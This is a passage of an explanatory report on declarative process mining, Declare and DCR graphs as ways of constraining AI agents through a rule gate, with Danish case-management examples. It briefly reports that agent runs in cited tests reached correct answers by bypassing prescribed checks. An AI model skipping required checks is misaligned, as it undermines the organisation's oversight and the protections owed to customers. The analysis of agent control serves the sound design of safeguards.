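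Many of the rules follow from others. If every *a* needs a later *b* and every *b* needs a later *c*, then every *a* needs a later *c*, so a separate rule for *a* and *c* is redundant. Maggi and colleagues reduced the 9,570 hospital rules to 1,522 by removing such rules, but that was still too many to read. They got a readable diagram only by using knowledge that was not in the log. They sorted some activities into administration, surgery and therapy, and asked only for rules that link different groups. One such rule was that chemotherapy in the bladder came after a transurethral resection, an operation through the urethra.

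Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving inconsistencies and redundancies in declarative process models*, used automata to find redundancies that involve longer chains of rules. Their program adds one rule at a time to a joint automaton and drops any rule that excludes no further trace. In six logs, between 25 and 90 per cent of the mined rules were redundant. The share was highest in a Dutch lender's log of loan applications, where 204 of 226 rules were redundant. One of these rules allowed an application to be finalised at most once. This already followed from the rules that each case contains exactly one partial submission and that each finalisation needs its own earlier partial submission.

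Redundant rules don't affect what a gate permits, but they make the model hard to change. In the small refund log, nine of the 55 rules permit the same single trace as the whole set. Suppose the shop wants to let the agent escalate and deletes the rule absence(escalate). The gate still permits only the one trace, because 19 other rules also forbid *verify, lookup, escalate*, including existence(refund) and not co-existence(verify, escalate). With the nine-rule version, the shop would have to delete only two rules to allow that trace.

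### Rules that hold because nothing happened

The 55 rules also include response(escalate, notify), which requires a notification after every escalation. The agent escalated twice and sent no notification either time, so the rule failed whenever it applied. Its support is still 80 per cent because the eight runs without an escalation satisfy it vacuously, meaning that the rule holds only because the situation it covers never arose.

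*On the relevance of a business constraint to an event log* (Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a log of 1,001 traces. In 1,000 of them, a person eats and then measures her glucose level. In the other, she drinks water and then measures her glucose level. The rules "measure after eating" and "measure after drinking water" both have 100 per cent support, but the second is based on only one trace.

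Earlier miners used a separate definition of "applies" for each template. Di Ciccio and colleagues replaced these with one test that works for any temporal formula. A program compares the state of the rule's automaton before and after each action in a trace. The action is relevant if it changes the rule's verdict or the set of actions that may come next. Under R2, a refund is relevant because it changes the verdict from temporarily satisfied to temporarily violated, whereas a lookup changes nothing. Under not co-existence(refund, escalate), the first refund is also relevant because it removes *escalate* from the permitted actions, though the verdict stays the same. A trace satisfies a rule vacuously if it complies and contains no relevant action.

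When the test was applied to a log from a 2013 process-mining contest, 1,272 rules from one template held vacuously in the entire log. That template requires two activities to follow in sequence after three others have occurred in sequence. Longer templates are especially prone to producing vacuous rules because the sequence that triggers them rarely occurs.

Removing vacuous rules can still leave uninteresting ones. In a log of road traffic fines, 16 rules from the standard templates passed the test in every trace, and all were about the activity *create fine*. The rules were that it always happens, that it comes before sending the fine or appealing to a judge, and that some activities never immediately follow it.

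A strict test against vacuity can make rules that matter for safety look poorly supported. Under the measure that Maggi and colleagues used, a rule about something that happens in 2 per cent of runs can never have more than 2 per cent support, even if it always holds. Many rules that an organisation would want for an agent concern rare events, such as a customer failing the identity check. Dividing by the number of runs in which the rule applied solves this problem, but the result may then rest on two or three examples.

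Counting how often a rule applied is hard if you only have the names of the activities. Di Ciccio and colleagues point out that two meals followed by one glucose measurement mean something different depending on whether one person ate both meals or two people ate one each. As with Anne's and Bob's refunds, the activity names are the same in both cases.

### Rules that hold separately but not together

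A minimum below 100 per cent can also let contradictory rules into the same model. The unsatisfiable set from the refund example, R1, R2, R4 and existence(refund), can come out of a log in which each of these four traces makes up a quarter of the runs:

| Trace | The one rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| verify, refund, notify | R4, no notification after a verification |
| verify, refund | R2, a notification after every refund |
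| refund, notify | R1, no refund without a verification |
| verify | existence(refund) |

Each rule holds in exactly 75 per cent of the runs, so a miner with that minimum keeps all four, and the resulting model permits no trace. In general, if k rules can't all be satisfied together, every run breaks at least one of them, so at least one rule holds in no more than (k − 1)/k of the runs. A higher minimum therefore excludes conflicts among a few rules but not among many.

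Di Ciccio and colleagues found such conflicts in real data. They mined the loan log, which covers 13,087 applications, with their tool MINERful at a minimum support of 75 per cent. The 306 resulting rules contained two conflicts. In one, three rules required that every application be pre-accepted, that completing the application be the next step, and that it not be the next step. By the formula above, three contradictory rules shouldn't all reach 75 per cent. These presumably did because MINERful counts single occurrences of an activity, not whole runs. Removing conflicts and redundancies left 130 rules. Another miner produced 69 rules from the same log, 28 of them redundant and none in conflict.

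Ielo and colleagues still describe contradictions as not uncommon in large mined specifications. The version of MINERful presented in *Declarative Process Mining with MINERful, Reloaded* (Iacometta and Di Ciccio, 2025) removes conflicts and redundancies as part of its normal operation, so consistency is largely a solved problem for mined models. However, automata cannot be used to determine whether the remaining rules are the ones an organisation wants.

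### Mining an agent's own runs

These failures all come from logs of human work, but most follow from the method and would occur with agents too. Elkoussy and Perez came close to mining agent constraints when they derived each task's rules from one correct run. That suited a benchmark with one right procedure, but it would be a poor way to specify a customer-service agent because a single run contains no variation.

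An organisation that collects more runs takes a risk if it includes every run that ended with the correct answer. Many of the correct answers in Schabert and Peters's tests came from runs that bypassed the prescribed checks. In a log selected this way, a mandatory check could easily fall below the minimum support, and the miner would discard the rule that the organisation needs most.

A mined model can also permit far more than the behavior recorded in the log. The miner builds rules only from activities in the log, so if the agent later gets a tool that deletes customer accounts, no mined constraint covers it and the agent may use it at any time. Dropping rules to make the model easier to read can also permit unobserved behavior. If the shop kept only the seven precedence rules that hold in all ten refund runs, the model would permit thirty refunds in a row, although no run in the log contains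 more than one.

Some newer miners also use a second log, made up of unacceptable runs, and search for rules that separate the two logs. This method suits agents better than hospitals because an organisation can deliberately produce bad runs by testing its agent with simulated malicious customers, although someone still has to sort the runs into acceptable and unacceptable.

Mining can make that sorting quicker. In the refund log, 28 rules have a support of 80 or 90 per cent. Only three different traces break any of them: the escalation, the early lookup and the missing notification. Judging a trace is the task that people do best, and a manager can settle all 28 rules by judging those three.

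### When written rules meet a log

The hospital study also started from the other end, with rules that somebody had written. Maggi and colleagues drew a small Declare model of how they expected the treatment to go and had a program repair it from the log. The program searched for constraints of the same types among the same activities, with at least 80 per cent support. It made several kinds of change:

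- It dropped the rule about which activity comes first.
- It strengthened precedence(preoperative screening, resection) to a succession.
- It added a rule that a tissue examination must follow every preoperative screening.
- It replaced a rule that a registration code requires an earlier nursing period with the rule that every nursing period must lead to a registration.

When a log doesn't match a written rule, either the staff broke a sound rule or the rule was wrong. This kind of repair always changes the rule to fit the log. That may be right for the starting activity, but the new succession rule requires every screening to lead to an operation. Most screenings did, but one purpose of a screening is presumably to find patients who should not have the operation. If a gate enforced the repaired rule, a doctor who cancelled an operation for good reason would break it.

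The building-permit study by Barbaro and colleagues has a related limit. Its constraints came from a net mined from the same log, so a violation shows only that an official did something unusual. To show misconduct, the rule would need authority from outside the log, such as a statute or a clinical guideline, and someone would have to check whether the case was a legitimate exception.

The same applies when the gate often blocks an agent for breaking a rule. Frequent refusals may mean the agent is unreliable, or the rule forbids a useful way to do the task. The number of refusals doesn't distinguish the two, so the organisation has to read some of the blocked runs before changing the rule or the agent.

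### What people who tried the languages thought

Evidence about practitioners is thin. Reijers, Slaats and Stahl asked in a 2013 paper whether declarative modelling was an academic dream or the future of process management. They held a workshop on Declare and Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graphs with ten industry professionals. Jalali (2021), in *Evaluating Perceived Usefulness and Ease of Use of CMMN and DCR*, reports that the ten found the languages easy to learn and that the workshop showed the potential of combining them with drawn workflows. This is compatible with the experiments in which readers struggled with combinations of constraints, because learning what one arrow means is much easier than working out what twenty arrows imply together.

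Jalali's own study compared DCR with Case Management Model and Notation (CMMN), an industry standard in which tasks and stages become available when certain conditions are met. Twenty master's students in Stockholm answered a questionnaire after about eight weeks of training and an exam in which they used both languages to model how a university course is run. Their median rating was about 5 out of 7 for both usefulness and ease of use, which on this scale means "slightly likely". Among the thirteen who answered again after seeing their exam results, the median for ease of use fell by one point, but the change was not statistically significant.

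Jalali concludes that both languages reach an acceptable level on both counts, which is a generous summary of "slightly likely". The paper cites Cronbach's alpha in support, but that statistic measures how consistently people answer related questions, not how much they like something.

One sample solution from the exam included restrictions that the assignment didn't require, such as allowing the course director to register course coordinators only once. Jalali notes that the director might later need to appoint another coordinator. Hand-written models can therefore be too strict even in a language chosen for its flexibility, and a gate that enforces such a model will refuse some of an agent's legitimate actions.

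### How a DCR graph stores its state

DCR graphs have had more practical use than Declare. Hildebrandt and Mukkamala introduced them in 2010. The boxes of a graph are activities, and the arrows stand for four basic relations:

- **condition**: *b* can't happen until *a* has happened.
- **response**: whenever *a* happens, *b* becomes pending, which means that it has to happen later.
- **exclusion**: when *a* happens, *b* leaves the process for the time being.
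- **inclusion**: when *a* happens, *b* comes back.

The state of a run, called the marking, records whether each activity has happened, whether it is pending, and whether it is included. A program that executes the graph ignores excluded activities when it evaluates the rules, and a run may end when no included activity is pending.

The refund rules need three arrows. R1 is a condition from *verify* to *refund*, R2 is a response from *refund* to *notify*, and R3 can be an exclusion from *notify* to itself. The marking then changes as follows.

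| Latest action | Happened so far | Pending | Excluded | May the run end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | – | – | yes |
| verify | verify | – | – | yes |
| refund | verify, refund | notify | – | no |
| notify | verify, refund, notify | – | notify | yes |
| refund | verify, refund, notify | notify | notify | yes |

The last row differs from Declare, where the second refund permanently violates the rules. In the DCR graph, the refund makes *notify* pending again, but *notify* is excluded, so the duty has no effect. The second refund goes through and the agent doesn't get stuck, but the customer never hears about the refund. To prevent this, the modeller has to add an exclusion from *notify* to *refund*, which makes the hidden dependency between R2 and R3 visible as an arrow.

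The marking takes only 120 yes-or-no values to represent the twenty separate response pairs that need over a million states in a joint automaton. But the marking alone doesn't show whether a deadlock lies ahead. Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026) note in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* that a graph can reach a deadlock, in which some activity is pending and none can happen. To rule this out in advance, a program has to translate the graph into an automaton.

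### DCR graphs in Danish public offices

Chalkidis and colleagues report that Danish public authorities use DCR graphs in their case-management systems. Their example is a legal guideline on study grants for students with disabilities. A caseworker may ask an applicant for more medical information and must then set a deadline, which the graph stores in its marking. The applicant can send the information or ask for an extension. Asking for an extension obliges the caseworker to decide on a deadline again. If the deadline passes before the applicant does either, the system executes an activity called *deadline expired*, which excludes both options. If the applicant acts in time, the graph excludes *deadline expired* instead.

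Several features probably helped adoption. With the DCR platform's annotator and simulator, a legal expert can trace each rule to the guideline and try out cases before anyone relies on the model. The same graph runs both the citizen's online form and the office's later handling of the case. The engine is a web service that existing commercial platforms can call, so an office doesn't have to replace its software. Researchers have built miners for DCR graphs, such as *DisCoveR* (Back, Slaats and colleagues, 2021), but the grant graph is a hand-written translation of a legal text.

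Chalkidis and colleagues are not neutral, since one works for DCR Solutions, the company behind the engine, and another, Hildebrandt, co-invented the language. They call the deployments successful but give no figures on errors or processing times. They do acknowledge that graphs become hard to understand and manage beyond 20 to 30 activities, and that current tools for translating text into graphs capture only the most basic elements and ignore data entirely.

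Declare has no comparable deployment. In *Towards Declarative Process Execution* (May 2026), Loebbecke, Voigt and colleagues found several miners for Declare but no actively maintained tool for modelling and executing Declare models. The review *Declarative Business Process Modeling* names FLOWer as one of the few declarative approaches to come from a commercial product. FLOWer let employees skip or redo activities within limits set by the available data.

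Loebbecke and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to what Declare leaves out, such as which service to call for each activity and what to do with the data it returns. These omissions matter less for agents, because the software around the model already handles tool calls and their results, so the constraints only have to determine whether a call may go ahead.

They also argue that executable models should forbid whatever the rules don't mention, because nobody can foresee every unwanted behaviour. They count DCR graphs as models of this kind, whereas Chalkidis and colleagues say that a DCR graph allows everything it doesn't forbid. Each description fits a different part of the language. A DCR graph forbids any activity it doesn't list, but it allows the listed activities in any order its rules don't forbid. The same is true of an agent with a fixed set of tools and temporal constraints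 on their use, as long as someone reviews the rules whenever a tool is added.

### A language model in front of the graph

Chalkidis and colleagues have also connected a DCR graph to a language model. Their prototype is a chatbot for an 11-page Danish guideline on what to do after close contact with someone infected with Covid-19. One exchange works like this:

1. The engine reports which activities are possible and which are pending. The program picks the first that is both, or otherwise the first possible one, and asks the citizen the corresponding question.
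2. The citizen chooses a ready-made answer or types her own.
3. The language model turns typed text into one of the permitted values. To the question whether she lives with the infected person, "No way, it is my neighbor" becomes "no". The model may also infer answers to other open questions, and the citizen has to confirm these.
4. The program checks that the value has the right type, such as a date or a number, and passes it to the engine, which updates the marking. The exchange ends when nothing is pending.

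The language model can't skip a mandatory question or reach a conclusion that the graph doesn't permit, but it can still misinterpret the citizen's answers. If it records "yes" when she meant "no", the value has the right type, so the engine accepts it and proceeds correctly from a false fact. To let the citizen catch such errors, the chatbot displays its interpretation below each answer and lets her change it. MENTOR's labeler can make the same kind of error.

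The prototype gives its language model much less freedom than a tool-using agent has. Even when the graph allows several activities, ordinary code chooses the next one, and the model only interprets answers. Chalkidis and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system. They plan to test it on invented cases that caseworkers have reviewed, because privacy rules prevent them from using real conversations.
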